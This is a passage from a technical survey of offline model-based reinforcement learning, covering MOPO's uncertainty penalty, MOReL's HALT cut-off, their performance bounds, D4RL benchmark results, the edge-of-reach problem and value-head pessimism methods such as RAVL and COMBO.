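$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

The penalised return $\tilde J(\pi) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_\pi[\tilde r]$ can't exceed $J_T(\pi)$, because the penalty is at least as large as anything the transition error could have added. MOPO trains its policy on $\tilde r$. If $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for that reward, the main result (Theorem 4.4) is

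$$J_T(\hat\pi) \ge \sup_\pi \big\{ J_T(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi) \big\}, \qquad \epsilon_u(\pi) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_\pi[u]$$

The proof is one line. For any policy $\pi$,

$$J_T(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde J(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde J(\pi) = J_{\hat T}(\pi) - \lambda\epsilon_u(\pi) \ge J_T(\pi) - 2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$$

The factor of 2 appears because the model may undervalue $\pi$ by $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$ and the penalty then takes off the same amount again.

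The trained policy therefore falls short of any other policy by at most an amount that depends on the model's uncertainty at the states and actions that other policy visits. This amount should be small for the policy that collected the data, so MOPO should roughly match or outperform that policy. MOPO matches the best possible policy only if the data cover what that policy does.

The constants in the bound are large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, $\lambda$ is 99 and no policy can earn more than 100. If the model misplaces 1 per cent of the probability at every step, $\epsilon_u$ is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the bound on the loss is 198, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With an error of 0.1 per cent, the bound is 19.8. The theorem explains why subtracting model error is the right kind of correction, but it does not certify the performance of a particular robot.

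### The penalty MOPO computes in practice

No one can compute an admissible estimator for a neural network that has to generalise, so the working algorithm uses a substitute. It trains seven networks and keeps the five that predict 1,000 held-out transitions best. The penalty uses the largest spread $\Sigma^i$ that any of them predicts for the next state and the reward together:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda \max_i \|\Sigma^i(s,a)\|_F$$

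Here $\hat r$ is the predicted mean reward, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Yu and colleagues describe it as the maximum standard deviation of the learned models.

This quantity measures the spread that the networks predict, not how much their predictions differ from each other. If all the networks predict that an outcome is noisy, the agent avoids it however much data it has. Yu and colleagues chose the measure to capture uncertainty from both noise and limited data, and they acknowledge that it has no theoretical guarantee.

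They also tune $\lambda$. For most datasets they tried 1 and 5 and reported whichever gave the better final performance, with 0.5 and 2 on two exceptions. Those values aren't comparable with 99, because a predicted spread has different units from a total variation distance. Choosing between them by final performance also requires test runs in the environment, which a strictly offline agent would not have.

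The penalty mattered most where the agent had to go beyond its recorded data. On the cheetah task that rewarded jumping, MOPO's average return was 4,017 with the penalty and −981 without it, with a standard deviation of 5,625 across the unpenalised runs. A penalty based on ensemble disagreement gave 3,577, and one based on the model's actual prediction error gave 3,819. On recorded data for ordinary running, the penalty hardly changed the average return (6,406 with it, 6,409 without) but reduced the standard deviation across runs from 429 to 35. A later section examines how well such uncertainty estimates track the model's errors.

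A penalty can't make up for missing data. Yu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged ant to run at an angle, using recordings of it running straight ahead. MOPO worked at 30 and 45 degrees, with returns of 2,531 and 2,571, but its return fell to 841 at 60 degrees and −503 at 90.

### MOReL's cut-off

Kidambi and colleagues use a detector that labels a state-action pair as known if it can guarantee that $D_{TV}(\hat T(s,a), T(s,a)) \le \alpha$, and as unknown otherwise. The model may still be accurate on an unknown pair, but the agent has no guarantee that it is.

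MOReL then builds a pessimistic copy of the learned environment with one extra state, called HALT. A known state-action pair leads wherever the learned model predicts, but an unknown pair always leads to HALT. Each step in HALT has a reward of $-\kappa$. Every other step keeps its ordinary reward, including the step on which the agent takes the unknown action.

The agent can never leave HALT. If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and $\kappa = R_{\max}$, its return from HALT is $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the lowest possible. MOReL thus treats every unknown action as leading to this worst case.

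Let $J_p(\pi)$ be the return of $\pi$ in this pessimistic copy, $\mu_0$ and $\hat\mu_0$ the true and estimated distributions of starting states, and $T_U^\pi$ the number of steps before $\pi$ first takes an unknown action in the real environment (infinite if it never does). Theorem 1 gives a bound in each direction:

$$J_p(\pi) \le J_T(\pi) + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} D_{TV}(\mu_0,\hat\mu_0) + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

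$$J_p(\pi) \ge J_T(\pi) - \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} D_{TV}(\mu_0,\hat\mu_0) - \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha - \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T_U^\pi}\big]$$

The factor $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is the difference between the best and worst possible returns, which is 200 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$. The starting-state term multiplies this difference by the share of starting-state probability that the agent assigns to the wrong states.

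The $\alpha$ term covers errors on known pairs. The model can misplace up to $\alpha$ of the probability at each step, and here the effects add up to $19{,}800\,\alpha$ over the whole horizon. This requires as accurate a model as MOPO's constant does.

The HALT term appears only in the lower bound because sending the agent to HALT can make a policy look worse but never better. The term is smaller when the first unknown action comes later, falling from 73 if that action comes after 100 steps to 1.3 if it comes after 500.

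A smaller $\alpha$ shrinks the error on known pairs but makes more pairs unknown, so the HALT term grows. At $\alpha = 0$, the detector would have to label as unknown any pair whose prediction isn't guaranteed to be perfect.

If the planner falls short of the best policy in the pessimistic copy by at most $\epsilon_\pi$, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the truly optimal policy $\pi^*$ by at most

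$$\epsilon_\pi + \frac{4R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} D_{TV}(\mu_0,\hat\mu_0) + \frac{4\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T_U^{\pi^*}}\big]$$

The two error terms each have a factor of two because the errors can make the chosen policy look better than it is and the optimal policy look worse at the same time. With enough data and a perfect planner, only the HALT term remains, and it depends on whether the optimal policy leaves the known region.

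No offline algorithm can avoid that loss entirely. Kidambi and colleagues show that in some environments where the optimal policy spends a small share $\epsilon$ of its discounted time outside the dataset, every offline algorithm loses at least $\frac{R_{\max}}{4(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac{\epsilon}{\log(1/(1-\gamma))}$. The corresponding upper bound for MOReL is $\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon$. The two bounds have a similar form, but for $\epsilon = 0.001$ and the constants above, the lower bound is about 0.5 and the upper bound is about 20.

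The working version replaces the guarantee with disagreement among MOReL's four models, $f_1,\dots,f_4$. A pair counts as unknown if

$$\max_{i,j}\|f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\|_2 > \text{threshold}$$

where the threshold is again a setting to tune.

### Soft penalty or hard cut-off

In this example, $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the estimator $u$ correctly bounds the transition error. A cautious policy stays in familiar states and receives a reward of 0.5 per step. A crossing policy takes one uncertain step ($u = 0.3$, no reward) to reach familiar states where it receives 1 per step. A drifting policy receives 1 per step in states where every step is slightly uncertain ($u = 0.15$).

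| Policy | Predicted return | With soft penalty, $\lambda = 5$ | With cut-off at $u > 0.2$ | Lowest true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Crossing | 99 | 97.5 | −99 | 69.3 |
| Drifting | 100 | 25 | 100 | 6.3 |

The last column assumes that all of the doubtful probability goes to a dead end with no reward. The crossing then succeeds 70 per cent of the time and returns 0.7 × 99 = 69.3. The drifting policy has a 15 per cent chance of hitting the dead end at each step, so its return is $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.85) = 6.3$.

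With any $\lambda$ between about 0.07 and 163, the soft penalty ranks the crossing policy first, which is the best choice by that standard. The cut-off picks the drifting policy, because a doubt of 0.15 is under the threshold and incurs no penalty, however often it recurs. No threshold would allow the crossing policy and exclude the drifting one.

With $\lambda = 99$, the value from MOPO's theorem, the crossing policy has a penalized return of exactly 69.3. The drifting policy's is −1,385, far below any return it could actually get. This value of $\lambda$ penalizes every uncertain step as if the agent could lose the full 100 there, although an agent that keeps drifting soon has little return left to lose.

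The cut-off does better when a mistake is more serious. If the dead end gives a reward of −1 per step instead of 0, the crossing policy's lowest return is 0.7 × 99 − 0.3 × 99 = 39.6, which is less than the cautious policy's return. A cut-off at 0.1 then gives the right choice, but a soft penalty with $\lambda = 5$ still favours the crossing. Yu and colleagues say a potential benefit of their approach is that the agent can take a few risky actions and then return to safety. Whether this is a benefit depends on what happens to an agent that fails to return.

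Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two. Their model is an energy function $E(s,a,s')$, trained to give low numbers to plausible next states and high numbers to implausible ones. If even the most plausible next state has an energy above a threshold $\delta$, the pair belongs to a set $\mathcal{U}_\delta$ and the rollout stops. Outside that set the agent pays a soft penalty for disagreement about the value of the next state. The trained policy falls short of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ by at most the sum of two terms, one for each part:

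$$\underbrace{2\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t \le H,\; (s_t,a_t)\notin\,\mathcal{U}_\delta} \gamma^t u(s_t,a_t)\Big]}_{\text{soft penalty}} \;+\; \underbrace{p_\delta \cdot \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}}_{\text{cut-off}}$$

Here $p_\delta$ is the probability that $\pi^*$ ever enters $\mathcal{U}_\delta$, and the sum covers only the steps outside that set, up to a horizon $H$.

The sum resembles MOPO's penalty, with $\beta$ as a scale factor, and the final term resembles MOReL's HALT term. The main advantage over MOPO is that the uncertainty estimate has to be valid only outside $\mathcal{U}_\delta$, where the model has data to learn from, rather than everywhere.

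The bound also averages the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path, while MOReL's $\alpha$ has to cover the worst known state-action pair. But its final term is not discounted. If the optimal policy is certain to enter the forbidden set after 500 steps, this adds 200 to this bound and 1.3 to MOReL's.

The method is less pessimistic than MOReL because, when a rollout stops, Fang and colleagues set the remaining value to zero rather than to the lowest possible return. Zero is a lower bound on the return only if rewards can't be negative.

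### Scores on D4RL

D4RL is a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 of its datasets (three robots, four qualities of data). On six of them, MOPO had the highest average score of the methods compared. Across all 12, it averaged about 37, compared with about 24 for MBPO, the unpenalised method it extends. The penalty did not always help. On expert-level data for a hopping robot, MOPO scored 23.7, compared with 56.0 for MBPO and 111.9 for plain imitation of the data.

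Kidambi and colleagues first tested MOReL on 20 datasets of their own, where it had the best result on 12. A later version of the paper adds results on D4RL, where MOReL averaged 64.4, CQL (a pessimistic method without a world model) 54.9, and MOPO 36.6. The researchers also ran MOReL's planner without the HALT state. It often did as well as the best methods without a world model, but on several robots its performance fell after a few hundred updates, as one would expect if the policy had begun to exploit the model. With HALT, learning was steady, and the pessimistic return never rose far above the true one.

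These figures are now out of date, and they don't show whether a soft penalty or a hard cut-off is better. In a 2026 table by Fang and colleagues, MOPO averages 70.3 on the same 12 combinations of robot and data quality, nearly twice its original score. The increase probably comes from later implementations, tuning and revisions to the data. Fang and colleagues' own method averages 80.8, less than a point above the best earlier method in the table.

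High scores are also weak evidence that an agent has learned the reward well. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. Offline agents trained on these false rewards often beat the policy that collected the data, and occasionally beat agents trained on the true reward.

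A small grid world illustrates the reason. Reaching a key gives a reward of 1, touching lava gives -1, and the recordings stop early whenever the agent touches lava. A pessimistic algorithm gives its lowest estimates to runs that stop early, so under any of the three wrong rewards it learns to reach the key, where it can stay indefinitely, while copying the data fails. Pessimism makes the agent stay where it has data, and in many benchmarks staying there for long requires good behaviour.

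Li and colleagues tested five other algorithms, but their theory includes MOPO and MOReL. They suggest training offline agents on wrong rewards as a routine control, to show how much of an agent's performance comes from the reward and how much from the selection of data. They also warn that broader data can make an agent more sensitive to a wrong reward, because more kinds of behaviour then count as safe.

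### The missing reward term

The proofs for MOPO and MOReL assume that the agent knows the reward function, and Fang and colleagues also leave reward error out of their bound. But MOPO's experiments use a learned reward, and extending the telescoping lemma to that case takes one more step.

Write $J_{\hat T,\hat r}(\pi)$ for the return with learned transitions and a learned reward $\hat r$. Insert the return with learned transitions and the true reward, $J_{\hat T, r}(\pi)$, as a halfway point:

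$$J_{\hat T,\hat r}(\pi) - J_{T,r}(\pi) = \big[J_{\hat T,\hat r}(\pi) - J_{\hat T,r}(\pi)\big] + \big[J_{\hat T,r}(\pi) - J_{T,r}(\pi)\big]$$

The first bracket compares two rewards along the same imagined rollouts, so it equals the discounted sum of the reward errors. The second bracket is the original lemma. Together they give

$$J_{\hat T,\hat r}(\pi) - J_{T,r}(\pi) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_\pi\big[\hat r - r\big] + \gamma\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_\pi\big[G^\pi\big]$$

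If $u_r(s,a)$ bounds the reward error $|\hat r - r|$ and $u_T(s,a)$ bounds the total variation error of the transitions, then

$$J_{T,r}(\pi) \ge \hat{\mathbb{E}}_\pi\Big[\hat r - u_r - \frac{\gamma r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,u_T\Big]$$

and the argument behind Theorem 4.4 goes through with $2\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_\pi[u_r + \lambda u_T]$ as the handicap.

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, reward error has a weight of 1 and transition error has a weight of 99. Transition error is weighted more heavily because a wrong transition can change everything that follows, not just the score of one step.

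Reward errors can do harm despite their small weight. Real transition errors rarely reach the worst case behind the 99, but each unit of reward error counts in full. If a reward head predicts 0.5 too much in a state where the agent can stay still, it adds 50 to the predicted return, as in the previous section, even if every transition is predicted perfectly. The average is also taken over imagined states that the policy has learned to seek out, so a low error on the recorded data is weak evidence that the average is low.

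Only overestimates can invalidate the lower bound on the true return. An underestimate makes the score more cautious than necessary, but it can also hide a good policy from the agent, so the penalty should still account for it.

In a footnote, Yu and colleagues propose handling unknown rewards by treating the reward as an extra entry in the state, so that the admissible estimator bounds the error on the next state and the reward together. This is valid but crude. If the true reward is exactly 0.5 and the model predicts exactly 0.501, the two values never coincide, so the total variation distance is 1, the maximum. The theoretical penalty is then 99, even though the error can change the return by at most 0.1 if the agent repeats it forever.

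MOReL has no such provision, and its detector compares only predictions of the next state. If a reward head were off by at most $\epsilon_r$ on every pair that the agent can reach before HALT, the upper bound in Theorem 1 would gain a term of $\epsilon_r/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for an error of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.99$. The condition must also cover the unknown pair that triggers HALT, because the agent still collects the ordinary reward for that step, and a reward head would have to predict that reward where the agent lacks data.

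Li and colleagues supply part of the missing argument. They analyse slightly modified versions of both algorithms for environments with finitely many states and actions. Given enough data, the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover. This holds for every reward function that matches the recorded rewards on the data and takes any values from $-R$ to 1 elsewhere, so the penalty on unseen state-action pairs also protects against unknown rewards for those pairs. But in this setting each pair either occurs in the data or doesn't. A neural network also predicts rewards for pairs near the data, and a detector that uses only next states may classify such a pair as known even when the reward head's prediction is wrong.

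### A penalty aimed at the reward

An agent with several reward heads $\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_K$ could keep the two doubts apart:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat r_k(s,a) \;-\; \beta_r\,\mathrm{sd}_k\big[\hat r_k(s,a)\big] \;-\; \beta_T\, u_T(s,a)$$

The four heads in the first section predicted 1, 1, 3 and 3 for the corridor. If all the transition models agreed on where the corridor leads, MOReL would mark the step as known and credit the full average of 2. With $\beta_r = 1$, the formula above gives 1.

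MOPO's practical penalty does include the reward's standard deviation, but only as one entry among many. Suppose the model predicts 17 state variables and a reward, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The norm of these standard deviations is $\sqrt{18 \times 0.01} = 0.42$. If the reward's standard deviation rises by 0.2, to 0.3, the norm rises to 0.51, so $u$ increases by only 0.09.

Weighting all the entries equally in the norm also ignores how much each one matters for the task. In the jumping task, the relabelled reward includes 15 times the cheetah's gain in height. An error of 0.1 in the predicted height therefore shifts the reward by 1.5, while an error of 0.1 in the angle of a leg doesn't affect the height bonus for that step.

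An agent can also be uncertain about the transition but certain about the reward. A robot on ice may be unable to predict where its next step will take it, yet know exactly how much energy the step will use. A penalty on transition error will be large here, as it should be, because the robot's later rewards depend on where it lands. MOPO subtracts that penalty from the reward only because the reward is a convenient place to apply it. The penalty can therefore be large when the agent is certain about the reward, and zero when it is very uncertain about it. The next section covers evidence that such penalties mainly correct errors in the value estimate.

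A cut-off for reward doubt could be much milder than HALT. If the agent trusts the transition but not the reward, it only needs to replace that reward with the lowest possible one and let the rollout continue. With rewards between −1 and 1, this lowers the score by at most 2 for each doubtful step, while ending the rollout in HALT can lower it by up to about 200.

Recent agents still take the penalty from the states. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MOBODY*, train an agent on a million transitions from one simulated robot and only 5,000 from the target robot, which moves differently because of changes in gravity, friction or body shape. The agent learns a reward function $\hat r(s,a,s')$ from both sets of data, using recorded next states and predicted ones in equal measure. It then trains on

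$$\tilde r = \hat r(s,a,s') - \beta\, u(s,a)$$

where $u$ is the standard deviation of the next state across seven models, taken for whichever state variable the models disagree about most.

MOBODY's scores over 32 gravity and friction tasks total 1,427, against 893 for MOPO and 986 for the best competing method. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because MOBODY also uses a different dynamics model and trains its policy differently.

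Computing the penalty from the predicted states is defensible here because Guo and colleagues assume that both robots have the same reward function. The agent can therefore learn the reward from all the data, but it has only 5,000 examples of how the target robot moves. Because $\hat r$ depends on the next state, disagreement about that state also partly reflects uncertainty about the reward. But if all seven models predict the same next state and $\hat r$ is wrong for that state, $u$ is zero and the agent trains on the wrong reward without a penalty.

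## Pessimism about the value estimate

MOPO and MOReL lower the rewards along an imagined rollout, but in most agents those rewards make up only a small part of a plan's score. The rest comes from the value head, which estimates the return after the rollout ends. The effect of a reward penalty therefore depends on whether it also changes that estimate. Several agents instead apply pessimism directly to the value estimate.

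### How much of a score the value head supplies

An agent that imagines $k$ steps and then consults its value head scores a plan as

$$\hat R = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t\,\hat r_t + \gamma^k\,\hat V(s_k)$$

If the reward is the same at every step and never stops, the value head's share of the total is exactly $\gamma^k$.

| Imagined steps | Value head's share, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Value head's share, $\gamma = 0.997$ |
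|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 98.5% |
| 15 | 86.0% | 95.6% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 74.0% |

The rows for 5 and 15 steps are close to the training horizons of MuZero and DreamerV3. The share can be very different when rewards are uneven. At the junction from the first section, a planner that looks two steps ahead doesn't need a value head. If the only reward lies 200 steps away, the value head supplies the whole score until the agent gets close.

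### Penalties in training and at decision time

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.997 must choose between two doors that lock behind it. It reliably earns a reward of 0.9 per step behind the first door, for a return of 300. The reward head predicts a reward of 1 per step behind the second, for a return of 333, but this prediction is doubtful, so the designers want to subtract 0.5 from it.

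Subtracting the per-step penalty of 0.5 during training makes the value head learn from the reduced rewards. The second door's return then falls to 0.5/0.003 = 167, and the agent takes the first door. If the penalty applies only when the planner compares five-step plans, the second door loses 2.5 and still scores 331, so the agent takes it. The decision-time penalty would have to be 6.7 per step, about 13 times as large, to change the choice.

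A penalty that covers only the imagined steps also favors delay. Suppose the agent can wait outside the second door and earn 0.9 per step there. Going in at once scores 330.8, but waiting five steps and then going in scores 332.8, because the uncertain steps now fall beyond the planner's horizon. The comparison is the same at the next step, so the agent never goes in, even though every plan it makes ends with going in.

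Decision-time penalties do have an advantage, which is that an engineer can change their strength without retraining anything. Feng, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World*, used one in a robot that first learns from recorded data and then practises for at most 20 trials. Their agent builds on TD-MPC, a planner with a reward head and a value head. It trains several value heads $Q^{(i)}$ and subtracts their disagreement from every term of the score, including the last:

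$$\hat R = \sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^t\big(\hat r_t - \lambda u_t\big) + \gamma^h\big(\hat Q_h - \lambda u_h\big), \qquad u_t = \mathrm{sd}_i\big[Q^{(i)}(z_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent state. The penalty is large enough to matter because $u_t$ measures uncertainty about the long-run return rather than a single reward, and the penalty counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. If the value heads have a standard deviation of 30 at every step, the penalty on a five-step plan with $\lambda = 1$ and a discount of 0.997 is about 179.

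On a real robot arm, the agent reached a target in 72 per cent of attempts before any practice, compared with 50 per cent for plain TD-MPC. After 20 trials, it picked up an object in 50 per cent of attempts, compared with 28 per cent for TD-MPC. These gains can't all be attributed to the penalty, because Feng and colleagues also changed how the value heads learn and how the agent samples its data. *TD-MPC2* (2023) adopted the same decision-time penalty for an agent trained on 80 tasks.

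The penalty doesn't measure errors in the reward head. There is only one reward head, and the value heads learn from recorded rewards, so a mistake in the predicted reward doesn't make the value heads disagree. The value heads may still disagree in the same unfamiliar places where the reward head is wrong, in which case the penalty helps indirectly.

A recent agent of the same family puts pessimism back into training. In Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientTDMPC*, a policy network learns to imitate the planner, and the agent regularly replans from stored states to refresh the examples it imitates. It never carries out those refreshed plans, so the environment can't expose the errors they exploit. The penalty applies at exactly this point. With $N_f$ models of the dynamics and $N_v$ value heads, each pairing $(i,j)$ gives its own score for a plan, and the replanning maximises

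$$\frac{1}{N_f N_v}\sum_{i,j}\hat Q(i,j) - \beta\,\hat\sigma, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{i,j}\big[\hat Q(i,j)\big]}{N_f N_v}$$

Dividing by $N_f N_v$ assumes that all the scores are independent, but many of them share a model or a value head. Evers and colleagues acknowledge that this makes $\hat\sigma$ too small. Together with two other changes to the planner, the method matched its predecessor's final performance with 57 per cent fewer environment steps.

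Here too there is a single reward head. The predicted reward for the first step of a plan is identical in every pairing, so an error in it adds nothing to $\hat\sigma$. At later steps the pairings feed different latent states to the reward head, so $\hat\sigma$ includes the variation in predicted reward between pairings, but not an error that all of them share.

### The edge-of-reach problem

Even a penalty applied in training affects the value head only at states where training updates it. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that agents like MOPO never update their value estimates at some states, and that errors at those few states can spread to all the others.

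The value head in these agents estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. For each stored transition from $s$ to $s'$, training moves the estimate towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

This is a Bellman update. It corrects the estimate at $s$ and takes the estimate at $s'$ as given, which is known as bootstrapping.

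Imagined rollouts start from recorded states and stop after $k$ steps, usually between one and five. The last state of a rollout appears only as the next state $s'$ in an update, so that rollout never updates the last state's own value. This is harmless if another rollout reaches the same state at an earlier step, because the state's value is then updated. Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it at step $k$ but no policy can reach it sooner. Suppose an agent moves along numbered squares, one per step. If the data cover squares 1 to 10 and rollouts last five steps, squares 11 to 14 get updates, but square 15 never does, however many rollouts the agent generates.

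The network can only extrapolate a value for square 15. If that value is wrong by $\epsilon$ and the rollout ends there at step $k$, bootstrapping adds an error of $\gamma^{k-t}\epsilon$ to the estimate at step $t$. With a discount of 0.99, an error of 10 at the end is still about 9.6 four steps earlier.

The error can also grow with each update, because a single network computes the values of all the squares, and raising one estimate tends to raise its neighbours. Suppose the network always values square 15 at 5 per cent more than square 14. Leaving rewards aside, each round of updates then multiplies the estimate for square 14 by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, and after 500 rounds it has grown by a factor of more than 200 million. Real networks extrapolate less regularly, but in Sims and colleagues' runs on Walker2d (a simulated two-legged robot), the values passed $10^{10}$ when there was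 no penalty. Rewards there average about 4 per step, so the values should be about 400.

The policy makes this worse by steering the agent towards whatever has the highest estimate. Sims and colleagues observed this in a toy environment, a flat plane on which the agent's action is its next displacement. The model was exact, but rollouts lasted 10 steps while real episodes lasted 30. Performance improved for about 25 epochs (rounds of training), after which the policy began to drift towards places it had not tried. From about epoch 160, it reached edge-of-reach states and the value estimates exploded. The final policy took the agent to an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the reward.

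They then repeated the run but replaced the estimates at edge-of-reach states with the correct values. This affected 0.4 per cent of the states sampled in training and solved the problem completely.

### What happens when the model is perfect

The toy result suggests a test on the real benchmark. If penalties work by correcting errors in the world model, an agent with a perfect model shouldn't need them. Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator and kept everything else the same, including the short rollouts. The true simulator has no model uncertainty, so the penalties of MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE (a later method described below) fall to zero. The table gives D4RL scores for MOBILE and for Sims and colleagues' own method, RAVL, which applies pessimism to the value heads.

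| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average of nine datasets | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

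A better model made the agent far worse on Hopper and Walker2d, so the penalty must have been doing something other than correcting the model. The toy environment suggests that it keeps the policy away from edge-of-reach states, because these lie further from the data, where model uncertainty also tends to be higher. Subtracting 5 from a value of $10^{10}$ makes no difference, so the penalty presumably has to act before value estimates grow that large.

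The result on HalfCheetah medium barely changed, possibly in part because of rollout length. In their own method, Sims and colleagues used five-step rollouts on the HalfCheetah datasets and single-step rollouts on most of the others, and a single step leaves every newly reached state without updates.

The paper also found a modest correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement between value heads. It was 0.49 on one Hopper dataset, 0.43 on one Walker2d dataset and 0.27 on HalfCheetah medium. These correlations alone wouldn't show that older penalties worked by accident, and the collapse with the true model is much stronger evidence.

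### What this shows about learned rewards

The exploding values came from the value head, not from the agent exploiting the reward head. With a discount of 0.99, a value of $10^{10}$ needs a reward of about $10^8$ at every step, but Sims and colleagues found that the rewards the agent collected in its learned model stayed below 10. The average reward was also no higher in the model than in reality: 4.89 against 5.01 on HalfCheetah medium, 2.37 against 2.44 on a Hopper dataset, and 3.96 for both on Walker2d medium-expert.

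The reward is easy to learn on D4RL's robot tasks, however. It is mostly forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, with a bonus for staying upright on Hopper and Walker2d. A network that predicts the robot's movement well will get this nearly right, and it gets a training example at every step. RAVL's results are consistent with this, since replacing the learned transitions and rewards with the true ones adds only about two points on average once an agent has pessimistic value heads. Sims and colleagues say that models for these benchmarks are highly accurate, and that the two problems could occur together elsewhere.

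The findings don't apply to rewards that are hard to learn, such as a judgement about a camera image or a signal that arrives once per task. If the agent receives a reward of 1 on one step in a thousand and 0 on the rest, a reward head that always predicts 0 has an average error of only 0.001, even though it has learned nothing about the task.

Reward errors also don't have to be enormous to do harm. The error of 0.5 in the second section reversed the agent's choice, and nobody looking for values of $10^{10}$ would notice it. The true-model test can't show how much damage a poor reward head does, because it replaced the learned rewards along with the learned transitions.

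### RAVL: the lowest of several value heads

Reach-Aware Value Learning, or RAVL, removes the penalty on the model's uncertainty and trains $N$ value heads, each towards a target that uses the lowest estimate among them:

$$Q^n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q^i\big(s', \pi(s')\big), \qquad n = 1,\dots,N$$

As in any ensemble, the heads' estimates converge where training updates them and stay spread out at edge-of-reach states. If their errors at such a state are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest of ten estimates is on average 1.5$\sigma$ below their mean, by the same formula that gave the winner's excess among ten plans. Sims and colleagues used ten heads on every D4RL dataset except Hopper medium-expert, which needed 30. To keep the heads different from one another, they added a term from EDAC, a pessimistic method without a world model.

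Averaged over the 12 standard datasets, RAVL scored 77.3, compared with 70.3 for MOPO, 76.0 for EDAC and 80.0 for MOBILE. So it doesn't beat the best penalty on the model when that model is imperfect. The case for it is that it keeps working as models improve. (On image-based tasks, Sims and colleagues kept a model penalty alongside it.)

RAVL and EDAC use nearly the same update, but with different effects. EDAC trains on recorded actions and bootstraps from the policy's actions, so its heads disagree wherever the policy departs from the recorded behaviour. RAVL uses the policy's actions for both, so its heads disagree mainly about edge-of-reach states. This leaves the RAVL agent freer to try new actions in familiar states. On HalfCheetah medium, where the recorded behaviour is mediocre, RAVL scored 78.7 and EDAC 65.9.

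RAVL does not detect errors in the reward head, because every value head learns from the same $r$. If $r$ is too high, all the value estimates rise by the same amount, so they agree and their minimum is also too high.

Longer rollouts are another way to rely less on bootstrapped values. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes a trade-off in which errors in the value head build up over many updates when rollouts are short, and errors in the model build up within each rollout when they are long. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, use long rollouts, often of 64 to 512 steps, and drop the penalty. Longer rollouts put more weight on the reward head. With a discount of 0.99 and constant reward, the reward head supplies 5 per cent of the score after 5 steps and 47 per cent after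 64.

### COMBO: lower values on imagined states

RAVL needs value heads that disagree in the right places. Yu, Kumar and colleagues, in *COMBO*, avoid estimating uncertainty at all. COMBO lowers the value of whatever the policy does in imagined rollouts and raises the value of whatever appears in the data. Each round solves

$$\min_Q\; \beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{d_f}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

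where $\rho$ is the distribution of state-action pairs in imagined rollouts, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $y$ is the usual Bellman target, and $d_f$ is a mixture with a fraction $f$ of real data.

If the agent could store a separate value for each pair, setting the derivative to zero would give

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a) - d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)}$$

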